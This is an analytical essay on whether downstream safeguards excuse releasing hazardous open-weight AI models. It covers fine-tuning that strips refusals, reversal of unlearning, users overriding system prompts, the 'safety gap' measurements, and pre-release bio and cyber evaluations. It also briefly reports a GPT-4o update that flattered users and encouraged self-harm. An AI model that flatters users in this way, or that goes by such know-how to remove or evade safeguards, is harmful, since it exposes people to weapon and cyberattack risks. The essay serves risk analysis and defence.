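# Whether Planned Downstream Safeguards or Fine-Tuning Excuse the Release of Hazardous Open-Weight AI Models

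## Open weights, safeguards and the argument that protection can come later

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI have all released language models this way, and researchers, businesses and hobbyists build on them. Some models can also contribute to serious harm as released, for instance by giving competent help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Developers have sometimes answered this objection with the downstream-safeguard defence, which holds that protection will come later. On this view, other companies will add filters, further training will make the model behave safely, and anyone who skips or undoes those steps is the one to blame. Judging this defence requires knowing what a download contains and what it leaves out.

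### What is in the file

A model's weights are numbers, adjusted during training, that determine its output for a given input. The larger of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion weights, stored in a file of about 61 gigabytes. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. It runs on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Anyone who downloads the file can use the trained model without paying for the training.

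People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong because most developers withhold the training data and much of the code. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer the narrower term "open-weight" in *Beyond the Binary* because access to the weights is what lets someone repurpose a model.

A hosted model, by contrast, stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Every request passes through those servers, so the provider can log it, block it or close the account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of Anthropic, which discovered people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Some arrangements fall between the two. A provider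 may let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and outside companies can host weights that are also free to download. OpenAI does not serve gpt-oss through ChatGPT or its own programming interface, but other companies host it. Any filters a hosting company installs apply only to people who use gpt-oss through that company, so someone who runs the file at home faces none.

In the main stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, and it can add or remove behaviour. When the French company Mistral AI released its 7.3-billion-parameter model in September 2023, it published the base model together with an "Instruct" version for chat, fine-tuned on public instruction datasets. "No tricks, no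 proprietary data", the company wrote in *Mistral 7B* (2023). Others can fine-tune just as easily for other purposes. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### Which protections travel with the download

Built-in safeguards are part of a model's weights. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the training text and then trained the models to refuse a wide range of requests. Both safeguards come with the weights, although a recipient can try to remove them with further training.

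System-level safeguards are controls outside the model, such as input and output filters, usage monitoring and checks on account holders. They stay with the provider when the weights are released. A developer can package a filter with the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is well worth doing, but they add that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable it.

One common safeguard is the system prompt, a standing instruction placed ahead of the user's text. It can look built-in, but it is not part of the model. The technical paper *Mistral 7B* (2023), published a few weeks after the model's release, offered a system prompt for enforcing guardrails and reported that the Instruct model declined 100% of a set of harmful questions when using it. The prompt slightly lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 6.84 to 6.58. The weights determine how well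 the model follows such a prompt, but whoever runs the model can leave it out, so the 100% result applies only when that person chooses to include it.

### Why nobody can recall a release

The provider of a hosted model can fix a fault for every user by changing the copy on its own servers. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models. OpenAI could not reverse that release in the same way.

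Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people have copies on their own machines. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review with input from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept that a repository can take a model down and that this stops many casual wrongdoers. A motivated one can still look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Mistral made takedowns even less effective by first publishing its model as a torrent, a file that users share directly with each other. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* explained that such a file stays available as long as one person keeps sharing it.

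Patching is a separate problem because a developer can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, cannot guarantee that users will adopt it. With ordinary software, most users want the patch because the flaw exposes them to attack. Someone who wants hazardous output from a model has reason to keep the old file, which still works. A developer who promises to add protection later can therefore promise it only for future copies and willing users.

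### The defence in developers' own words

In its release post, dated 27 September 2023, Mistral described the Instruct model as a quick demonstration of how easily the base model could be fine-tuned, and wrote that it "does not have any moderation mechanism." The company said it looked forward to working with "the community" on ways to make the model respect guardrails, so that people could use it where outputs need moderation. According to 404 Media, which consulted an archived copy of the page, Mistral added the passage about moderation after Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, had posted examples of the model's answers to harmful questions. Röttger complained in part that if Mistral meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have been explicit from the start.

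A week later the company's co-founder Arthur Mensch made the argument more fully at a conference, as reported in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He called models "middleware", "almost as a programming language", which people can use to write both useful software and malware. Responsibility for safe distribution, he said, "lies with the application maker". The missing moderation "was not a mistake", because he thought the best way to make a model safe was to build one that can answer anything and then instruct it in what it may answer. He did accept that companies like his have a duty to give developers the tools to build guardrails.

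Mistral more or less kept to that. The system prompt came within weeks. In November 2024, thirteen months after the release, the company launched a hosted moderation service that sorts text into nine categories. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) called system-level guardrails "critical to protecting downstream deployments", but the service protects only applications whose makers choose to use it. The 2023 notice had set no date or minimum standard and named nobody to do the work. The licence allowed use "without restrictions", and Mistral never promised that anyone would use the tools it undertook to supply.

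OpenAI was more careful in its gpt-oss model card of 5 August 2025. It wrote that in some contexts developers and enterprises "will need to implement extra safeguards" to replicate the system-level protections of its hosted products. It also acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, or directly for harm, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. It said developers should filter or summarise the models' written-out reasoning before showing it to users, because OpenAI had deliberately left that text unrestricted. The models were also worse than OpenAI's hosted o4-mini at keeping to a system prompt when a user tried to override it. In one test, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.78 and o4-mini 0.92. OpenAI concluded that developers might be less able than OpenAI itself to block misuse through the system prompt, and noted that they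 could fine-tune the models to be more robust.

OpenAI claimed that the models follow its safety policies by default, and that gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's thresholds for high-risk capability even after its own staff had fine-tuned the model for harm. It did not promise to build the extra safeguards for anyone or make them a condition of use. Its *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss-20b is two sentences long and requires only that users comply with applicable law.

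Neither release is a pure example of the defence. Mistral 7B was a small model, and critics showed that it would answer ugly questions, but not that it made a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI based its decision mainly on its test results, and mentioned downstream safeguards to explain how others could build ordinary products responsibly. The two statements are still useful because they show how developers phrase the argument and how little they commit themselves to in making it.

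### Five premises

Put together from statements like these, and made as strong as it can be, the defence runs as follows.

1. The weights are an unfinished input, closer to a component or a programming language than to a product for the public.
2. Their intended use is safe use.
3. Someone will add safeguards, whether a downstream developer (anyone other than the original developer who modifies the model or builds it into a product), the wider community, or the original developer in a later version.
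4. Whoever omits those safeguards, or alters the model to remove them, bears the blame for the harm that follows.
5. The benefits of release justify whatever risk remains.

The comparison with an unfinished input and the allocation of blame come from Mensch's remarks. Mistral AI described the benefits in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), predicting that open models would be "precious safeguards against the misuse of generative AI" because public institutions and private companies could audit them for flaws. That claim is still disputed. In July 2026 more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly doubted that openness makes safeguards easier to develop.

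Developers' own practice gives less support to the premise about intended use. OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of open models for classifying content against a written policy. Chat was not an intended use, but OpenAI tested the models in chat settings because someone could use open models that way. In taking this sensible precaution, OpenAI conceded that a developer's intention does not determine what a downloaded model will be used for.

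The third premise has the weakest support. Mistral looked forward to guardrails, and OpenAI said that some developers would need them, but neither said that guardrails will exist wherever the model runs. The defence needs separate evidence of that to show that the release is safe.

Mensch also assumes that there is an application maker to take the blame. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately fills that role himself, so there is no company in between to install a filter. He is to blame for any harm he does, but the original developer may be too, since two parties can be at fault for the same harm. The defence therefore needs a separate argument that the developer is not at fault.

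### Excuse and justification

Lawyers and moral philosophers distinguish two answers to an accusation, justification and excuse. A driver who runs a red light to get a dying passenger to hospital offers a justification when he argues that running it was right in the circumstances. If his brakes failed without warning, he offers an excuse, accepting that what happened was bad but denying that he is to blame.

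The downstream-safeguard defence mixes justification with excuse. A developer who argues that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk is offering a justification, which depends on what the model can do, who gains from it and who could be hurt. A developer who says that somebody else omitted the filter or stripped out the refusals is offering an excuse, which depends on what the developer could know and control and leaves open whether the release was a good idea. A well-founded prediction that someone will add safeguards lowers the expected harm and so helps to justify the release. If the prediction was reasonable but turned out false, it may still excuse the developer who relied on it. Mensch gave both kinds of answer in one appearance, saying first that leaving out moderation was the right design and then that safety was the application maker's responsibility.

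An excuse has limited value here because it covers only a past release and does not permit the next one, just as a driver excused because the brakes failed may not set out again in the same car. It also depends on the developer not having been warned. A developer who has written, as OpenAI did, that attackers can fine-tune a model past its refusals cannot later claim to be surprised when they do. Even a good excuse does not take the weights out of circulation. Before a release, the developer can still decide against it, and so needs a justification rather than an excuse.

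### Two illustrative releases

How far a release needs later safeguards to justify it depends on the model, and two hypothetical releases show the range. In the first, a university group publishes a small model, referred to here as the research base model, so that others can study how language models learn. It has no safeguards and will continue an offensive passage just as it would a recipe. But it performs poorly in chemistry and computer security, and a determined person would learn more from a library.

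In the other, a company publishes a highly capable model with expert knowledge of biology and software vulnerabilities. The company's only safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it advises downstream developers to add filters. This is the refusal-only model. Its capability is realistic. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and CBS News reports that the Chinese company Moonshot claims "frontier-level performance" in some categories for its open-weight Kimi K3.

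Adding safeguards to the research base model would barely change its risk, because it has little hazardous capability, whereas the risk from the refusal-only model depends almost entirely on safeguards. Yet if someone runs a simple test by asking each model a hazardous question as shipped, the research base model may well produce an alarming but worthless answer, while the refusal-only model declines a question it could have answered correctly.

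## Judging a model by what can be drawn out of its weights

A simple test of the shipped model can mislead because "hazardous" can describe different things. It can refer to the model's default behaviour when someone downloads it and types in a request, or to its behaviour inside an application with all the recommended safeguards switched on. It can also refer to extractable capability, which is the most a capable downstream actor could get the released weights to do.

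### One model under three tests

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows how much a model's score as released can differ from its score after fine-tuning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenAI, tested it with long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. They put a human expert's score at about 20%. The released model scored roughly zero because it refused to answer. Adding the safeguards that OpenAI recommends to application makers could not have raised that score, since a filter only removes answers. The researchers then trained a copy of the model to stop refusing and improve at biology, and the copy beat the expert score.

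One test does not show that gpt-oss can help anyone build a weapon, and the copy did worse on others. But a developer who published only the zero would have accurately described the model's default behaviour while giving no idea of what an attacker could get from it. Reporting only default behaviour was common practice. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had disclosed about their open models and found no sign that any of them had tested a model with its safeguards removed. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations at all.

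The relevant meaning of "hazardous" depends on who is using the model. A customer uses a company's chatbot with the company's protections in place, so whether it insults or misleads him depends on those protections. Someone planning an attack will choose whichever setup helps him most. For severe and deliberate harm, a developer should therefore assess the capabilities that can be extracted from the model.

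Judging a model by what can be drawn out of its weights also affects which safeguards count. Refusal training reduces the hazardous help a model gives by default, but may leave its extractable capability about the same. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data could reduce both, if it works. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found it about as good at biology as o4-mini, a hosted model whose training data had not been cut in the same way.

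### The safety gap

Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research group FAR.AI, call the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them the "safety gap". What they want to measure is a model's ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. The obvious way would be to ask realistic questions about weapons and check the replies against expert answers, but they knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be dangerous. They used an estimate instead:

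effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions a model gets right on a public set covering biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but require knowledge related to harmful uses. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The safety gap is accuracy multiplied by compliance after someone removes the safeguards, minus the same product before removal.

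In Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for a model with 1 billion weights to about 85% for one with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance with harmful biology requests from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. At 95% compliance, the smallest and largest models would score about 0.52 and 0.81 (accuracy multiplied by compliance), while most of the originals scored below 0.05.

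The original models' scores stayed roughly flat as size increased, because the larger ones were more capable but also refused more reliably. Testing only these shipped versions would have missed the rise in capability. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

The trend is more informative than the scores. Each question has four options, so a model that answered every question by guessing would still score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that their figures are too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. They studied only two model families, both protected by ordinary refusal training, and cannot say how large the gap would be in models built to resist tampering. After their refusals were removed, some models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on harmless trivia questions, although the drop was smaller in larger models and another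 removal technique avoided it almost entirely.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues did more than remove refusals. They imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. They took on this attacker's role and trained the model in biology and cybersecurity, using OpenAI's best internal methods. They left out the third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI systems speeding up AI research, because they thought the model was far below the threshold and that a little extra training would not get it there.

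The threshold they cared about is the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The main comparison was with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, they also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

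| Biology test | Worst-case gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge of laboratory work | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in written protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Better by a statistically significant margin |
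| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

The modified gpt-oss was the strongest open-weight model overall in the biology comparison, by a small margin, and was about level with o3 or somewhat below it. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. The scores may also overstate its lead over the other open models, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same extra training and so underestimated how capable they could be made.

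The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, but the gain was within the margin of error and every version stayed below o3. On five simulated networks, four of which OpenAI rated easy, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which suggests that gpt-oss lacked general competence more than knowledge of hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code in private might accept that many tries, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3 in cybersecurity, so their results do not show how it compares with other open models.

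They concluded that release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and they say these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights. That conclusion combines an absolute judgement (below High) with one about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do.

### What the outside reviewers questioned

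Nobody outside OpenAI repeated the experiment. OpenAI said that because the training was expensive, it had asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. One assessor, the research nonprofit METR, worked under a nondisclosure agreement and with a limited scope. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not examine whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

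METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. Some were important, including one about the protocol-error test, the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An early version of the test had overestimated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again.

METR's remaining complaint was about the threshold for High. When it asked which scores would put a model there, OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" that weighs test results with other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. This weakens the most important step in the argument, because readers can check that the modified gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests but have to take OpenAI's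 word that o3 was safely below High. The margin may not have been wide, since by then OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, another of its hosted models, as High in biology.

Even so, the study is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because OpenAI tried to make its own model dangerous, reported where it succeeded and let outsiders criticise the attempt before release. The result, however, applies only to one model in August 2025.

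### How later models have moved the comparison

Wallace and colleagues expected the result to become outdated. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level. Open models have since become much more capable in cybersecurity.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hosted and open-weight models on the same cyber tasks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The strongest open model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only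 the older Opus 4.5, which accounts for the seven-month figure.

The best-known of these simulations is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the more capable Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due for release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The best American hosted models averaged 28.5 steps. They also took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results. Kimi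 K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 but had no verified solutions on the hardest set.

These simulations differ from the ones OpenAI used in 2025, so the scores are not exactly comparable. Still, the modified gpt-oss could not complete a mostly easy set of simulations without hints that year, and within a year an open-weight developer had a model that, without any malicious training, could sometimes carry out a long attack from start to finish.

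AISI probably slightly underestimated the capability that can be extracted from the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But its simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run company. AISI also used fewer long simulations than short tasks, and it treats the simulations as weaker evidence. The estimate covers only cyber capabilities, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about anything else, including biology.

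Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate, using the research group Epoch AI's cyber index to put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading models. Neither figure amounts to a safety margin, because a lag measured in months depends on how quickly the leading models improve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that by 1 December 2026 two hosted OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run. Open models would reach that level during 2027 if they stayed four to seven months behind. They may not, since AISI said in July that its estimate does not predict whether open models will reproduce the larger jumps that hosted models have made since April.

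### The objection that no tool could pass

Supporters of open release can fairly object that worst-case testing sets a standard no tool could meet. A good machinist can make a gun from ordinary steel, for example, but nobody asks steelmakers to test for that. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

A model can pass the test even if an attack removes its safeguards, so the complaint fails. Wallace and colleagues cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and OpenAI still released gpt-oss because it judged that the hazardous capability they could extract was below its threshold. The research base model would pass easily because it has so little hazardous capability to extract. Models fail if they have serious hazardous capability that only refusals block. The test also limits the attacker's resources, because someone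 rich enough to train an equally capable model from scratch gains little from the release.

A further reply is that the standard suits open releases because the developer has no control over the model afterwards. UK AISI and CAISI also switched off the safeguards of the American hosted models to measure their full capability, so testers are not singling out open models. But only the developer of a hosted model can still respond to a bad result by restricting or withdrawing the model, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers act at lower levels of capability when they plan an open release.

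This reply is sound, but loss of control alone does not justify requiring a worst-case study. The publisher of a chemistry textbook cannot recall every copy either, and we do not expect it to commission such a study. But an editor can read the textbook to see what it contains, while a developer cannot tell what a model will do by reading 116.8 billion numbers and has to test it. The possible harm also matters. If the worst a model could do were to write better spam, a study on a budget of millions would be absurd and the objection would be correct. The objection is not persuasive when the capability in question is help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack.

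The remaining part of the objection concerns which attacker to assume. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, complains that developers often leave this unstated, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI did state its assumption, choosing an attacker far more skilled than the novices its biology threshold covers. That choice is still relevant to the threshold because one skilled person can remove a model's refusals and post the result, as people have already done with many open models, and a novice then needs only to download it.

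### What testing before release can miss

Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limitation matters more for open weights, because the weights stay the same while people get better at using them.

Much of a model's practical ability depends on the software around it, which lets it run tools, keep notes and divide up a long job. Wallace and colleagues used simple software of this kind and acknowledge that more elaborate versions have improved results elsewhere. They also had fairly little specialist training material and did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. AISI likewise called its December findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity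 test* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI as saying that better software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could raise the scores, and that it had not measured how much the models would help a human attacker.

The cost of an attack can also change. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weaker model, but an attacker can afford many failed attempts at that price.

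Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Most of OpenAI's biology questions were harmless stand-ins for the real work, and a model that answers them well may still be of little use in a laboratory. But an overestimate is easier to correct than an underestimate. If OpenAI had held gpt-oss back and later decided it had been too cautious, it could still have published the weights. If someone now finds a much better way of using the weights, OpenAI can run its tests again but cannot change or recall the copies already downloaded.

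Some dangerous versions may not come from an attacker. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than the imagined attacker. METR's example is a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which others could modify further. OpenAI's scores from August 2025 would not apply to the start-up's model.

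## Whether safeguards added later reach the people who would misuse the model

The downstream-safeguard defence depends on a prediction that someone will add safeguards after release. Companies deploying the model might install filters, downstream developers might fine-tune it to behave safely, or the original developer might publish a safer version later. These safeguards can protect people who want them, but stopping someone who is planning harm is much harder because he can usually use the original model without them.

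### Who has to act, and who can decline

A filter protects only the deployment it is installed in, so protecting every deployment requires everyone who runs the model to install a filter and keep it on. A hospital building a chatbot or a hosting company with a reputation to protect will probably do this, but someone who wants help with a weapon can run the model without a filter. Safeguards added later also don't change copies that people have already downloaded.

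A single downstream developer can fine-tune the model to refuse dangerous requests and publish the safer version for everyone. But the original remains available, and a user who dislikes the refusals can choose it instead. He can also try to reverse the safer version's training. Existing copies of the original change only if their owners replace them.

The original developer is in the best position to make a safer version because it has the training data and can train a new model from scratch if necessary. Users then have to switch to the new version, and earlier downloads still work. But the new version may be more capable, which would give even a determined misuser a reason to switch. He would then be using a model with built-in safeguards, though he could still try to remove them.

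### What 99% adoption can hide

A high rate of safeguard adoption can be misleading. Suppose people run an open-weight model in 100,000 separate deployments, each with one user, and 99% of the deployments have safeguards. Ten of the users intend serious harm, and nine of those ten have left the safeguards out. Even if safeguards always worked where they were installed, they would stop only one of the ten.

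| | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who intend no harm | 98,999 | 991 | 99,990 |
| Users who intend harm | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| All users | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The safeguards stop one of the ten, so 99% adoption prevents only a tenth of the intended misuse. If intent had no bearing on who adds safeguards, the same 99% would prevent about 99% of it. What counts is adoption among would-be misusers, not average adoption:

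share of intended misuse prevented = adoption among would-be misusers × effectiveness against them

When misusers are this rare, the average adoption rate is almost useless for estimating adoption among them. If all nine misusers without safeguards added them, the average would rise only from 99% to 99.009%, even though intended misuse would fall to zero. If the 991 harmless users without safeguards added them instead, the average would rise to 99.991%, but the nine misusers would be as dangerous as before.

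Nobody knows what share of would-be misusers added safeguards reach. Casper and colleagues note that researchers struggle even to track how people use open-weight models in general. But there are reasons to expect the share to be low. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, even though filtered image generators are easy to find. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Dario Amodei argued that banning American companies from using open-weight models would not prevent cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. For the same reason, filters that legitimate businesses install are unlikely to stop these attackers. Anthropic sells access to hosted models and might have gained from such a ban, so commercial interest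 does not explain his argument against it.

Someone who misuses a model on impulse may use whichever chatbot is already open on his phone, and if its maker has added a filter, it may stop him. Many such people could end up using a model with safeguards without choosing it for that reason. But building a biological weapon or carrying out a long attack on a company network takes planning, and someone who plans has time to find a copy without safeguards.

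### Accidents and careless use

Later safeguards do much better against harm that nobody intends. A pharmacy chain that builds a chatbot does not want it to recommend a dangerous dose, so it has good reason to install a filter and check that it works. That filter protects the customers the chatbot could hurt. The share of businesses that add good filters is therefore a fair measure of protection against unintended harm, and if 99% of similar businesses add them, most customers will benefit. Later safeguards also work well for a model as weak as the research base model. A school that turns it into a homework helper and filters out offensive text has dealt with most of the problem.

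A careful company can also combine safeguards, so that a filter may catch a request the model failed to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this defence-in-depth and compares it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together against infection. The comparison assumes that the other layers still hold when one fails, but someone running the weights at home avoids all the provider's system-level safeguards at once. The report also includes layers outside AI, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. These are more promising against a determined attacker because he cannot switch them off. But the AI developer does not run them, so it is not obvious that it can take credit for them when it releases a model.

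Even adopters who want safeguards can lose them without noticing. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records to get better answers about its products may also weaken the model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on benign data degraded a model's safety training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopedia text, and the safeguards they had added after the main training quickly became ineffective, although nothing in the text concerned biological threats.

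Narrow training can also have broader effects. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) described models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code.

Given these findings, fine-tuning is a less dependable source of safety than the defence assumes, since the developers who are supposed to make a model safer may accidentally make it less safe. They can guard against this by repeating safety tests after each round of fine-tuning and by adding a filter, which fine-tuning does not alter. A developer who invites others to fine-tune its model should at least tell them about this risk and these precautions.

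### Refusal training and attempts to make it last

A person planning harm will not add a safeguard to the model. Any protection against him therefore has to be in the model when he downloads it and survive any changes he makes to it.

Refusal training, the usual built-in safeguard, leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. Anyone with the weights and modest technical skill can remove current built-in safeguards at low cost. People who disagree about open weights agree on this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released models as "relatively easy to remove", and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting access, accepts that removing them takes minimal computing resources.

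Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to undo. Some simulate tampering during training so that the model learns to keep its safeguards when someone later tampers with it. Others use "unlearning", which tries to erase hazardous knowledge from a finished model. Researchers often measure durability by how many steps of fine-tuning a safeguard withstands. Each step adjusts the model's weights once, after it has processed a small batch of examples.

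These defences perform much better in the papers that propose them than in tests by other researchers. According to Casper and colleagues, the researchers who propose a safeguard often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When others attack the same kinds of safeguard, the best have lasted only several hundred steps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in their 2025 update, cite studies in which fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, so developers have little reason to use them.

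### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues suspected that these methods fail because they are applied too late. Once a model has learned something, later training tends to hide the knowledge without removing it. Their August 2025 study, from the open research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested whether a model never trained on the hazardous material would be harder to make dangerous.

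The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In a less strict version, a second program examined the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those that appeared harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

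O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They had to revise the test first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice version. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version in which they could not compare the possible answers. Filtering did not lower their scores in other subjects.

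The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models showed substantial resistance throughout, and it lasted more than ten times as long as in models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on the encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back either, so a company adapting a filtered model would be much less likely to restore the hazard by accident.

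But a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions, and the filtered models did well on them when given a passage containing each answer, as a search tool might provide. An additional safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked once the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

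How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if he can find the right passage himself, the model may add little to what he could learn by reading it. That is reassuring when the answer is in one paragraph, but less so when he needs help connecting and understanding many technical papers. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also be worse at finding good sources on it, as people are, but they know of no test of this in large models.

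O'Brien and colleagues also admitted that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Someone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They put more hope in the difficulty of obtaining good training text, noting that the public dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. Producing truly hazardous material would probably take rarer expertise. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) later estimated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing needed to undo the filtering would cost less than $100 if suitable data were available. So the data is the main obstacle, at least until someone who has it shares an altered model.

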